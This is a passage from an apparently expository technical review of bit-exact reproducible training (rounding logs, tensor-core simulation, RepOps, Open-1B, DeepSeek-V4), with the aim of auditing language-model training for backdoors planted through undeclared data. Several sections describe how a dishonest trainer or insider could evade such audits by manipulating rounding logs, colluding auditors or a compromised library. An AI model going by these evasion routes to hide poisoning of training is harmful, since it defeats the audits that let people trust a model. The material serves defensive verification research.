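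A trainer who may abandon a run and ask for a new seed regains this freedom, because they can keep restarting until they get a seed that suits them. The auditor should record every seed issued and require the trainer to explain each abandoned run and keep its checkpoints. If a hardware fault stops a run, the trainer should resume it from the last checkpoint with the original seed and data order.

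## Exact replay on a different GPU

An auditor who wants an exact match may not have the GPUs used in the original training. An outside auditor may own a different type of GPU, and a company that orders an audit years later may have scrapped the originals.

### Why GPU models disagree

GPU models differ in the number and size of their compute units and in their memory caches, so software splits a large matrix multiplication differently on each. This alone can change the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

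Most of the arithmetic takes place in tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. A tensor core adds several products at once. It lines them up against the largest, cuts off any digits beyond a fixed width, and adds what is left. NVIDIA documents little of this, but Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out the details by feeding chosen numbers into 11 types of GPU. With 16-bit inputs and 32-bit results, they found these differences:

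| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 |

Tensor cores on different GPUs sometimes use the same arithmetic. A B200 processes 16-bit inputs exactly as an H100 does, but with 8-bit inputs, the H100's dedicated circuits keep 13 binary places and the B200's keep 25.

Badash and colleagues give an example in which two GPUs disagree about a sum of four products:

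(65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001)

The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020, and an L40S returned 0. The order of addition can explain both results. A 32-bit number near 65504 cannot change by as little as 0.001, so a small product is lost when the GPU adds it to a large one. If the large products cancel each other separately, both small products remain in the sum. Adding strictly from left to right would give 0.001, because only the last product would remain.

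The difference in this example probably comes more from the software than from the tensor cores. Badash and colleagues found that the L40S's tensor cores have the same structure as the A100's, and Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two behave identically with 16-bit inputs. If all four products had entered a tensor core together, both GPUs should have returned 0. The A100's answer makes sense if its software put the large products in one partial sum and the small ones in another.

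The same seed can produce different random numbers on different GPU types. Srivastava and colleagues found that a random-number function in PyTorch gave identical results on five GPU types only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. The function spreads larger requests over parallel threads, and the GPUs did this differently, so the team had to generate longer lists in smaller pieces.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

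Srivastava and colleagues made exact replay possible on different GPUs by having the trainer save some extra information. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits in both the forward and backward passes. Differences between GPUs' results start in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding does not remove a small difference between two GPUs' results when the results lie on either side of a halfway point. Suppose that the trainer and auditor both round to one decimal place, and that the trainer's GPU computes 0.2499 and the auditor's 0.2501. The trainer gets 0.2 and the auditor 0.3, so rounding has increased the difference from 0.0002 to 0.1. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor uses the log to round down too.

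The auditor should not copy every rounding direction, however. If the trainer computes 0.2999 and the auditor 0.3001, both get 0.3, but the trainer rounds up and the auditor rounds down. Copying the trainer's direction would give the auditor 0.4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if

|x − round(x)| > τ,

where x is the computed value and τ is a threshold. For other values, the trainer logs "ignore". If ε is the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, and the two GPUs never differ by more than d, any threshold from d to 0.5ε − d will work.

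The team set a threshold for each type of layer by comparing GPUs on random inputs. The thresholds were 0.305ε for convolutions, which involve long sums, and 0.499ε for normalisation layers, where results hardly differ between GPUs. If values are spread evenly between the 32-bit numbers, the trainer logs a direction for about 39% of a convolution's outputs and 0.2% of a normalisation layer's.

Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 (117 million weights) on Shakespeare. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly in every pairing. When they rounded without using the log, the weights diverged.

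| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or disk writes | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made | about 25 | about 21 |

These times come from an unoptimised prototype. They may understate the extra time the method takes, because the baseline may already include the slowdown from 64-bit arithmetic. The method is still far faster than a cryptographic proof, which would let a client check training without repeating it. One such system took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images, whereas training and auditing a similar step with the rounding log took 6 seconds.

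Storage is a bigger problem. At 96 MB per step, the log for 100 epochs of ResNet-50 would take up about 7.5 terabytes, compared with 92 MB for the model's weights. Almost all of the log is unnecessary, since the auditor made only about 25 corrections per step, out of some 456 million entries. Rounding more coarsely made disagreements rarer. When the team also cleared the last six bits of each 32-bit number, the auditor needed no corrections in the tests and accuracy did not change, but training took longer. A long run would probably still need an occasional correction.

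A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the log. Wherever the two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a halfway point, the trainer can choose which way both round. With n such choices, the trainer can pick from 2<sup>n</sup> models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not allow an arbitrary backdoor, because all these models come from the declared data and settings and differ only in rounding. This is plausible, but 25 choices per step add up to about two million over the ResNet-50 run, and small changes can accumulate. The auditor should at least check that each correction involves a value close to a halfway point. The published algorithm omits this check, so a trainer could log false directions for other values.

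Arun and colleagues object that disagreements are not guaranteed to stay within the extra bits, and prefer to make every chip add in the same order. The method would also have less room for error with the 16-bit formats common in large models. Rounding from 64 to 32 bits leaves 29 spare bits, but rounding from 32 bits to bfloat16 leaves only 16. By a rough estimate, GPUs would disagree about the rounding about 8,000 (2<sup>13</sup>) times as often, which would also give a dishonest trainer many more choices.

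### Finding the disputed step

Once both sides can reproduce the same weights exactly, they can settle a dispute by searching their Merkle trees for the first checkpoint on which they differ. Srivastava and colleagues took this method from *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), which builds on earlier work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed the method for Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants can jointly check only very small computations.

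Comparing one pair of hashes shows which half of the disputed stretch contains the first difference. For a run of a million steps, with a checkpoint at each, the stretch shrinks as follows:

1,000,000 → 500,000 → 250,000 → … → 1

This takes about 20 comparisons, since log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9. The judge then recomputes only one step. Exchanging more hashes per round reduces the number of rounds. If each round divides the stretch into 100 parts, three rounds are enough. Anyone who fails to answer in time loses the dispute, so a dishonest trainer gains nothing by stalling.

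Hashing every step would be slow for a large model. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer averages of a model with 8 billion parameters. Hashing a million steps would take 174 days on the same computer, so they begin with only a few checkpoints.

They also continue the search within the disputed step, which consists of many operations such as matrix multiplications. Each side hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the judge looks for the first operation where the two sides' hashes differ. If the inputs match but the outputs do not, the judge recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the inputs differ, the judge can tell from the earlier hashes which side misreported them.

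A company investigating its own staff could use this search to find the cause of a mismatch. If an insider added an undeclared batch at step 612,407, a re-run of the declared training would first differ from the original at that step, and the company could check who had access at that time. The search takes little compute, but the auditor must first repeat the run at least up to the altered step.

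Teutsch and Reitwießner also worried that people who never find errors will stop checking carefully. Their system requires someone to submit a wrong answer to about one task in a thousand, and pays a large reward to whoever catches it. A company could similarly test its auditors by planting false segments.

### Imitating the trainer's tensor cores

Keeping a rounding log requires the trainer to change how it trains. Badash and colleagues leave the training alone and let the auditor imitate the trainer's tensor cores on an ordinary processor, or CPU. Their system, Hawkeye, relies on a series of tests that reveal how a tensor core calculates:

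- **Order of addition.** They gave one group of products large values that cancelled out and made all the others tiny. If the result was the same as when the group was all zeros, the tensor core had added that group separately. The A100's generation adds the running total and the first eight products, then the other eight. The H100's generation adds all sixteen and the running total together.
- **Precision.** They added 1, −1 and a small power of two, which they made smaller until it disappeared. On the A100's generation, 2<sup>−24</sup> was the smallest that survived. The H100's generation keeps one more bit.
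- **Rounding.** They replaced the small number with 1.5 × 2<sup>−24</sup> and got back 2<sup>−24</sup>, one of several results showing that the tensor core cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.
- **Standard form.** Floating-point numbers normally have one digit before the binary point, but 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 needs two. Moving the point first would have cost the tensor core a digit at the other end, but 2<sup>−24</sup> survived beside 2.25 and −2.25. The tensor core therefore adds the products before putting them in standard form.

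Further tests covered numbers close to zero and numbers too large for the format. Badash and colleagues report that the resulting simulators matched every result, both on 4096×4096 matrix multiplications and in a more detailed test on 100,000 random 16×16 multiplications.

Simulation is very slow. On an Apple M4 Pro, Hawkeye took between 41 and 53 seconds to do one 4096×4096 multiplication, or roughly 2.7 billion operations per second. The GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiments needed about 360 trillion operations per step, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. At Hawkeye's speed, replaying one step would take about a day and a half, and replaying all 18,000 would take about 75 years. Badash and colleagues consider a slow CPU acceptable because the auditor needs to reproduce a computation only once. That is reasonable for a judge recomputing one disputed multiplication,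 but a full audit would need a much faster version, perhaps one that runs on GPUs.

Hawkeye also cannot yet replay a complete training run. It does not reproduce convolutions or attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to each other. It covers only NVIDIA GPUs, and the team has not yet built it into a model or tested it on training spread over many GPUs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the same general approach to five of AMD's data-centre GPUs.

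Testing cannot prove that a simulator is always right, because there are too many possible inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their simulators with real GPUs on up to ten million random inputs, but a user still found a mismatch involving extremely small numbers. They have since corrected it. For an auditor, such an error is much more likely to raise a false alarm than to hide tampering.

### Reconstructing NVIDIA's software

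Tensor cores multiply only small blocks, so software must decide how to split a larger multiplication and combine the results. Many developers leave this to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library. Hawkeye's tests bypassed cuBLAS by sending instructions straight to the tensor cores. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) worked out the order of cuBLAS's additions.

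The researchers placed three numbers in a sum that otherwise contained only zeros: 1024, −1024 and 2<sup>−15</sup>, which is too small to register when added to 1024. In one sum of 576 terms, they kept the tiny number at position 0 and moved the large pair one position at a time. The tiny number was missing from the result until the pair reached position 192, where the large numbers began cancelling in a separate part of the sum. After that, the tiny number survived at every position of the pair except 383, where the pair straddled a second boundary. cuBLAS had therefore divided the sum into three parts of 192 terms each.

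Yang and colleagues used such tests to build tables of the methods cuBLAS uses for different matrix sizes, then wrote programs that add in the same order. On NVIDIA's GB300, these programs matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix sizes with 16-bit inputs. The other 60 differed because of a bug in cuBLAS that left the last few terms out of some very long sums. Auditors have to reproduce such bugs too, or their weights will differ from an honest trainer's.

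The programs also matched cuBLAS on the GB200 and H100, except where the bug occurred. On the GB300, they ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed for larger multiplications, which makes them far more practical than simulation on a CPU. But the team compared each program with cuBLAS only on the same type of GPU, and did not test whether one type could reproduce another's results. The programs do not cover attention, and the team did not measure a whole training run.

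The order of addition can also change with the cuBLAS version, and a driver update can change a program's results, so a training transcript should record both versions. An auditor could in principle combine Yang and colleagues' tables with Hawkeye's model of the tensor cores to reproduce complete matrix multiplications on another type of GPU, but neither team has replayed a training step this way.

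### Avoiding rounding errors altogether

If no addition needs rounding, the order makes no difference. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, achieve this for the main sums in training with MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. Each number in this format has one of a few simple values between −6 and 6, multiplied by a scale that it shares with 31 others. If a<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are the inputs to a sum of products, expressed as whole numbers in suitable units, then every partial sum is exact as long as

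Σ|a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub>| < 2<sup>24</sup>,

because a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>24</sup>. Separate checks ensure that the results are neither too large nor too small for the format.

Calculating this total for every output would take too long, so the system first uses a quick upper bound on it, such as the largest |a<sub>k</sub>| times the sum of the |b<sub>k</sub>|. If that and two tighter bounds fail to show that the result is exact, the system recomputes the sum by a slower, exact method. It uses the slower method from the start for attention and most weight-gradient calculations, where the quick checks rarely succeed.

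Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. The losses, final weights and optimizer states were identical, whether they used one GPU or four. With the vendors' usual software, the losses differed from the first step, by up to 13% on web text and 20% on code. AMD and NVIDIA GPUs round intermediate results differently, so making both add in the same order would not have been enough to produce identical results.

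The results also stayed the same when the team changed the number of AMD GPUs and how the work was divided among them during a run. This would help an auditor who has fewer GPUs than the trainer. On larger inputs, each step took 12% to 61% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training, but no longer than in training with 16-bit numbers.

The team tested the system on at most four GPUs at a time. The trainer has to use it from the start, so it does not help an auditor replay a training run that used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

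## Open-1B, a model whose every training step can be replayed

Gensyn, a company building a market in computing power for AI, has trained a language model called Open-1B under the rule that any training step must give identical bits on different hardware. The model, released in September 2026, has 1.6 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens of public text and code, using six machines with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. Donaghy and colleagues, who built it, published enough of the run for anyone to repeat a step on one ordinary device, such as an Apple computer, and compare the result with the original.

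Few developers try to make every training step replayable, even among those who publish their data and code. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes a fully open search agent, calls differences in hardware and software "unavoidable" and says a second run from the same inputs would likely end in different weights.

### Making every chip round alike

Open-1B depends on RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which Arun and colleagues introduced in *Verde*. RepOps replaces the usual routines for matrix multiplication and the other calculations in a training step. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum:

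C<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>i1</sub>B<sub>1j</sub> + A<sub>i2</sub>B<sub>2j</sub> + … + A<sub>iK</sub>B<sub>Kj</sub>.

The entries do not depend on one another, so RepOps lets a GPU compute many of them in parallel and in any order. Within each entry, RepOps adds the terms in the same order on every chip.

A fixed sequence is not enough, because chips can compute a × b + c in two ways. They can multiply, round, add and round again, or use a fused multiply-add, which rounds once at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.05 × 1.05 − 1.10. The exact product is 1.1025. With one rounding the answer is 0.0025, but with two it is 0, because the product is rounded to 1.10 before the subtraction. Compilers choose differently on different chips, so RepOps always rounds twice.

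Chips also differ in how they handle subnormals, which are numbers so close to zero (below about 10<sup>−38</sup> for 32-bit numbers) that the computer stores them with reduced precision. Apple's GPUs treat them as zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. Since RepOps cannot make Apple's GPUs keep them, it makes the other chips treat them as zero too. Division by a whole number can also give different results, because ordinary processors divide and round correctly, whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. RepOps therefore uses the reciprocal everywhere.

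Random numbers need a different solution, since the same seed can give different numbers on different GPUs. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so every chip gets the same number at that position whether or not it has calculated the earlier ones. Open-1B's starting weights come from such a generator with the seed 42, so an auditor can produce them independently. Programmers customarily use 42 as a default, so there is little reason to suspect that Gensyn searched for a seed with a special effect.

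Adding in a fixed order is slow, partly because it rules out tensor cores, which provide much of a GPU's speed but group additions in ways that vary between generations. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this problem by converting the inputs of most matrix multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers. The GPU adds the products as 32-bit whole numbers without rounding, so tensor cores can add them in any order and get the same result. The conversion loses some precision, but the loss is identical on every chip. Rhyner and colleagues' 4-bit system also relies on exact sums not depending on order.

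### An order for the data and the gradients

In ordinary training, the number of GPUs affects which examples share a batch. Each GPU has its own loading program and random number generator, so adding a GPU changes the order of the examples. An auditor with one GPU would train on different batches from a trainer with 48.

Open-1B's data order does not depend on the cluster. A random number generator that starts from the seed picks which of four sources supplies the next document. Two more generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The program joins the chosen documents into one long sequence of tokens and cuts it into numbered windows, W<sub>0</sub>, W<sub>1</sub>, W<sub>2</sub> and so on, each with 4,096 tokens to train on. It then assigns window W<sub>m</sub> to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R, the number of GPUs. Changing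 R changes which GPU reads a window, but not what the window contains or which step uses it.

The 48 GPUs must also combine their gradients in a known order. NVIDIA's standard communication software chooses the order according to the number of GPUs and the connections between them, which a single device cannot imitate. Gensyn replaced it with two procedures. Within a machine, the eight GPUs first exchange pieces of their gradients without doing any arithmetic, so that each GPU holds all eight versions of one piece. Each then adds its eight versions in order of GPU number. Between machines, the gradients are combined in pairs, and then in pairs of pairs. If g<sub>0</sub> to g<sub>5</sub> are the gradients from the six machines, the sum is

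((g<sub>0</sub> + g<sub>1</sub>) + (g<sub>2</sub> + g<sub>3</sub>)) + (g<sub>4</sub> + g<sub>5</sub>).

### Replaying 48 GPUs on one device

With the order settled, a single device can do the cluster's work by computing each GPU's share in turn. For most of the run, each step used 4.7 million tokens, divided into 288 small batches of four windows each, with six batches per GPU.

1. Load the weights and the optimizer's averages, and rebuild the step's 288 batches from the data and seed.
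2. Compute the gradients for the six batches that GPU 0 processed, and average them.
3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine, adding each result to a running total in order of GPU number. Multiply the total by 1/8.
4. Repeat this for the other five machines, combining their gradients in the pairs shown above.
5. Multiply by 1/6, let the optimizer update the weights, and compare a hash of the new state with the published one.

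This saves a great deal of memory. A full gradient for Open-1B takes about 6.4 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, so storing all 48 would take about 310 gigabytes. With the running total, the program doesn't have to keep each GPU's gradient. When it sums between machines, it combines two partial results as soon as they form a pair and moves any that are waiting to disk, so only the two gradients it is adding have to be in working memory.

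The training program skipped five updates whenever the gradient's length exceeded 5, which happened twice. Exact arithmetic also ensures that a replay computes the same length and skips the same updates. Without exact arithmetic, rounding could push the length from just below 5 to just above it, and an honest replay might skip updates that the trainer had made.

### From a checkpoint to the step in question

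Gensyn published the pretraining data, the training and evaluation code, a checkpoint for every hundredth step, a hash for every step, and the replay program. The program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips, and ordinary processors. The hashes cover the data batches, gradients, weights, and the optimizer's averages.

A hash can confirm a training state but cannot restore it, so to check step 40,051, an auditor has to load the checkpoint for step 40,000, replay the next 50 steps to reach the right starting state, and then replay step 40,051 itself. Checking a randomly chosen step means replaying about 50 steps on average. The auditor can also check each intermediate step against its own published hash, and may as well continue to the next checkpoint and certify the whole stretch.

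Replay time depends heavily on the device. One machine with eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, or about 5,300 per GPU. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 25 hours to replay a hundred. Consumer hardware would usually take longer. Because the whole run would take one H100 about two years and five months, Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the audit among many people.

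### Covering all 80,957 steps

The run had 80,957 steps. If volunteers each check one step and somebody assigns the steps, covering the run takes 80,957 audits. If they pick steps at random, it takes far more, because they increasingly pick steps that others have already checked. When k of N steps remain unchecked, the next audit has a k/N chance of covering a new one, so it takes N/k audits on average to do so. The expected total is therefore

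N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N × (ln N + 0.577).

For Open-1B, this comes to 80,957 × 11.88, or about 962,000 audits. Most of the effort goes on the last few gaps. The expected number of unchecked steps after a random audits is about N × e<sup>−a/N</sup>:

| Random audits | Steps still unchecked, on average |
|---|---|
| 81,000 | 30,000 (37%) |
| 243,000 | 4,000 (5%) |
| 405,000 | 550 (0.7%) |
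| 810,000 | 4 (0.005%) |

It would be more sensible to assign each auditor a different stretch between checkpoints. There are 810 stretches, so 810 auditors with one H100 each could cover the run in about two days, allowing for the larger batches near the end. Together they would do as much training computation as the original run. If auditors chose stretches at random, covering the run would take about 5,900 audits and about seven times as much computation.

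Gaps in checking matter because each step trains on many documents. Open-1B's documents average 1,356 tokens, so a typical step contains about 3,500 documents. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would easily fit into one step, although a model might not learn a backdoor from a single update. If volunteers had checked 10,000 of the 80,957 steps, an insider who altered one step would still have an 88% chance of escaping detection.

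How much of the run outsiders have checked is unknown. Neither the paper nor Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, as of mid-November 2026, gives a count of completed audits. Donaghy and colleagues report that technical problems interrupted the run, so they trained the model in seven segments. Each time they restarted from a saved checkpoint, they repeated some steps and compared the hashes with those from the previous segment. These comparisons tested the procedure on the original cluster, but an independent auditor should still check the restarts first, because an insider could substitute a different state there.

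### When auditors disagree

The audit depends on auditors reporting their results honestly. A dishonest trainer could recruit accomplices to volunteer for the altered step and report a match. A false report of a mismatch is less of a problem, because anyone can repeat the step and refute it.

In *Verde*, Arun and colleagues had already considered unreliable participants. The team needed a way to check work in Gensyn's market, where suppliers may own anything from a data centre to a MacBook. Their method, refereed delegation, gives the same task to two or more suppliers. The client accepts the results if they agree. If they differ, a referee with little computing power searches for the first operation on which the suppliers disagree and recomputes only that operation.

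The referee will always accept an honest supplier's result, even if every other supplier is dishonest. If two of three suppliers collude on a false result, a majority vote would accept it, but the referee would reject it because it tests the disputed calculation itself. The guarantee fails only if all the suppliers are dishonest. If they agree on a false result, there is no dispute to investigate, and if they disagree, the referee still accepts one of the false results.

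Open-1B's published hashes link each mismatch to a known step, so the first part of the search is already done. The guarantee carries over only if every step has at least one honest auditor. Suppose a fifth of the volunteers are accomplices and a coordinator assigns three people at random to each stretch. The chance that all three people on a given stretch are accomplices is about 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. This requires repeating the run three times instead of once. Random assignment is essential because accomplices who could choose their stretches would all choose the altered one.

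A company checking its own staff would probably rely on one internal team as the auditor. An alteration then goes undetected only if the trainer and the auditor are both dishonest or if someone has compromised both their systems. Arun and colleagues warn about such shared weaknesses and give the example of suppliers who use the same data centre.

Refereed delegation at least doubles the computation, because at least two suppliers do the whole task. It still takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of the same work, which Arun and colleagues estimate would take at least 10,000 times as much as the task itself.

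### The price of identical bits

Pretraining Open-1B took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training. Throughout the run, the GPUs ran at about 5% of their theoretical maximum speed. To find out how much of the slowdown came from making training reproducible, Donaghy and colleagues implemented the same model in PyTorch with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and compared the two versions' speeds without hashing.

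| | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one machine | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| Tokens per second, six machines | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |
| Share of maximum speed, one machine | 40.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Share of maximum speed, six machines | 26.6% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Times slower than PyTorch, one machine | | 12.2 | 6.8 |
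| Times slower than PyTorch, six machines | | 8.8 | 5.2 |

The figure of 5.2 somewhat understates how much slower RepOps is. PyTorch lost speed on six machines because the network between them was slow, and a company with a faster network would probably see a gap closer to the one on a single machine. The 8-bit version also uses a number format that takes less computation. When both RepOps and PyTorch used 16-bit numbers on one machine, RepOps was 12.2 times slower.

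Hashing took about six seconds per step however many machines there were, because each of the eight GPUs in a machine always had the same amount of data to hash. This was 4.9% of the total time with one machine but 21.4% with six, because each step was much shorter. With six machines, the system processed 169,400 tokens per second, while PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many. Over the whole run, hashing took about five and a half days. Much of this time looks avoidable. The program copied the data from the GPUs to the machine's main processor to hash it, and Gensyn plans to hash it on the GPUs instead. An auditor who only needed to compare checkpoints could also manage with one hash per hundred steps, but would have to replay more steps to locate a mismatch.

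Communication between machines added less overhead. On six machines, combining a block of 804 megabytes in a fixed order took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's software. On two machines, the fixed order was 13% slower. The procedure is poorly suited to six machines because it works in pairs, and two machines are left over after the first four have combined their results.

The early results for RepOps looked much better. Arun and colleagues reported that training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer than usual on an A100 GPU, and 374% longer on a T4, an older GPU with less memory. They tested RepOps on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers. The ordinary software probably gained little from tensor cores there, so giving them up slowed RepOps less. Developers rarely train large models that way, so the Open-1B measurements are a better guide to the slowdown they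 would see.

The 8-bit format saved time but made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, the model's training loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.2 means that the model typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability. Open-1B's loss on text outside its training data fell by about the same amount, from 2.78 nats to 2.58, over the last seven-eighths of its training, between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens.

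Reproducibility caused this only indirectly. RepOps can also use 16-bit numbers, but Gensyn chose 8-bit numbers because the reproducible 16-bit version would have been about 1.7 times slower. With 8-bit numbers, the gradients in one early version grew out of control after about 2,000 steps because the scales used to convert weights into whole numbers drifted away from the weights. The usual remedy is to round numbers up or down at random, but that would have required another reproducible random number generator. Gensyn instead recalculated the scales from the weights at every step.

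On standard tests, Open-1B does worse than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size that was trained on ten times as many tokens. It averages 25.4 against 31.9 over the main set of tests. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of a short text, it scores 48.6 against 67.5. It does better on one set of science questions, scoring 36.2 against 26.1. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the lower overall score to less training, which was partly due to RepOps' slowness. The comparison does not separate the effect of less training from the effect of the 8-bit format.

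### What a match would say about backdoors

Donaghy and colleagues write that such audits make it possible "for the first time" to detect backdoors planted through undisclosed data. Their central argument is sound because the replay must match exactly, so there is no margin of error that could hide an undeclared document or an edited weight, and a mismatch can't be blamed on the choice of hardware.

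The claim to be first is more debatable. Srivastava and colleagues had already replayed training exactly on different GPUs, and Xia and colleagues had replayed fine-tuning on matching GPUs. Open-1B is new in covering the whole pretraining of a language model on a cluster and in letting outsiders check it. Donaghy and colleagues also did not plant a backdoor to see whether volunteers would find it. The hashes would certainly differ at the altered step, but only a real audit can show whether enough people would volunteer to reach that step.

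Even replaying every training step would not show that the declared data is free of problems. The data consists of 332 million documents, most of them web pages. Gensyn relied on filtering by the people who compiled the four sources and added only simple filters of its own.

All nine authors work at Gensyn and have a commercial interest in these claims. In December 2025, Gensyn began selling a cryptocurrency token for use on its network, and its announcement promoted the network's "deterministic verification". This is a reason to want outside confirmation, though it does not make the measurements wrong, and the paper openly reports the slowdown and the poor test scores.

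Such confirmation is harder to get because RepOps is proprietary. Auditors check Gensyn's model with Gensyn's own library. As with Thompson's compiler, malicious code in the library could alter the original run and every replay in the same way, so all the hashes would match. Using different hardware helps only a little, since Gensyn also wrote the library's versions for other chips.

Proprietary software can also become unavailable or change. Gensyn distributes a developer tool based on RepOps that runs finished models and issues receipts, which other people can check by repeating the computation. According to its documentation, some components come from Gensyn's servers under the company's licence. The documentation also warns that one update changed the exact output of a normalisation operation, so some older receipts may no longer pass. An auditor of Open-1B would need the version of RepOps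 that Gensyn used for training, and would depend on the company to keep supplying it.

An independent implementation would solve most of this. Its programmers would have to follow the same rules about order and rounding, but a match would no longer depend on trusting Gensyn's code. The 8-bit multiplications would be the easiest part, because any correct program adds whole numbers to the same total. Attention, normalisation and the optimizer would take more work, since every rounding has to agree. The programmers could start from RepDL, Microsoft's published library for reproducible deep learning, which Arun and colleagues credit as the first open-source one to fix the order of operations. They would have to change its conventions wherever they differ from those of RepOps. A company that adopted this kind of training for internal audits would face the same issue on a smaller scale, and should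 have separate teams train the model and maintain the library that checks it.

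## DeepSeek-V4 and deterministic training at large scale

Open-1B trained slowly because its steps had to match across different hardware. Determinism on matching hardware should slow training much less, and some large developers already train this way for reasons unrelated to audits. DeepSeek explains how it does so in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on two language models. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as Open-1B, and trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 80 times as many.

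### Why developers want identical runs

One reason to make training deterministic is debugging. The loss can jump during a long run, as it did with DeepSeek-V4, and engineers want to repeat the steps before the jump to find the cause. If rounding varies between runs, the jump may not happen again, and an engineer who changes something can't be sure that the change prevented it. Determinism also helps reveal faulty hardware, because a GPU that produces different results for the same calculation is probably malfunctioning.

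The other main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and then trains on it. Developers usually generate the text with one program and train with another. If the two round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which can make training unstable. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, reports a test of this on a model with 1.7 billion weights. Over 100 steps, the model earned less reward when the two programs rounded differently than when they matched exactly. DeepSeek wanted the bits to match across pretraining, post-training and use of the finished model. This also requires that the result for a text not depend on what else the GPU is processing.

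### Fixing the order of additions

A GPU contains many small processors, often more than a hundred, and several may have to add to the same number in memory. The usual method is an atomic addition, in which the GPU lets one processor read the number, add to it and write it back before another can start. No contribution gets lost, but the processors add in the order they finish. That order varies from run to run, so the rounding does too. DeepSeek, which says the problem arises mainly in the backward pass, made changes in three places.

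- **Attention.** In the forward pass, each token draws information from earlier tokens. In the backward pass, an earlier token's gradient therefore collects contributions from many later tokens, which different processors handle. DeepSeek gives each processor its own buffer, a separate area of memory where it adds up its contributions. The GPU then combines the buffers in a fixed order.
- **Mixture-of-experts layers.** Each of these layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains 384 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only six of them, plus one that handles every token. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs constantly send each other tokens. If several write to the same buffer at once, the tokens' positions depend on which arrives first. DeepSeek works out the token order on each sending GPU in advance and gives each sender its own part of the buffer.
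- **Matrix multiplication.** DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, mainly so that results would not depend on what else was in the batch. DeepGEMM mostly avoids splitting one long sum among several processors. Where a matrix is too small to keep the GPU busy otherwise, each processor saves its part of the sum separately, and a second program adds the parts in a fixed order.

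DeepGEMM is also easier to audit than cuBLAS because its code is public. Yang and colleagues had to work out cuBLAS's order of addition by experiment.

### What determinism costs

DeepSeek writes that these programs have "minimal performance overhead" and that its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases, but it gives no measurements for either claim. It also does not compare the speed of a training step with and without determinism, or describe a test in which two long runs ended in identical weights.

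Better measurements exist for attention. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company ByteDance, repeated one backward pass ten times on identical inputs. With atomic additions, the largest difference in the gradients averaged 4.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> when each token could draw only on earlier tokens, as in most language models, and 2.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> when tokens could draw on the whole text. When the additions ran in a fixed order, the difference was zero. The inputs were random numbers, so the differences in a real model may be larger or smaller.

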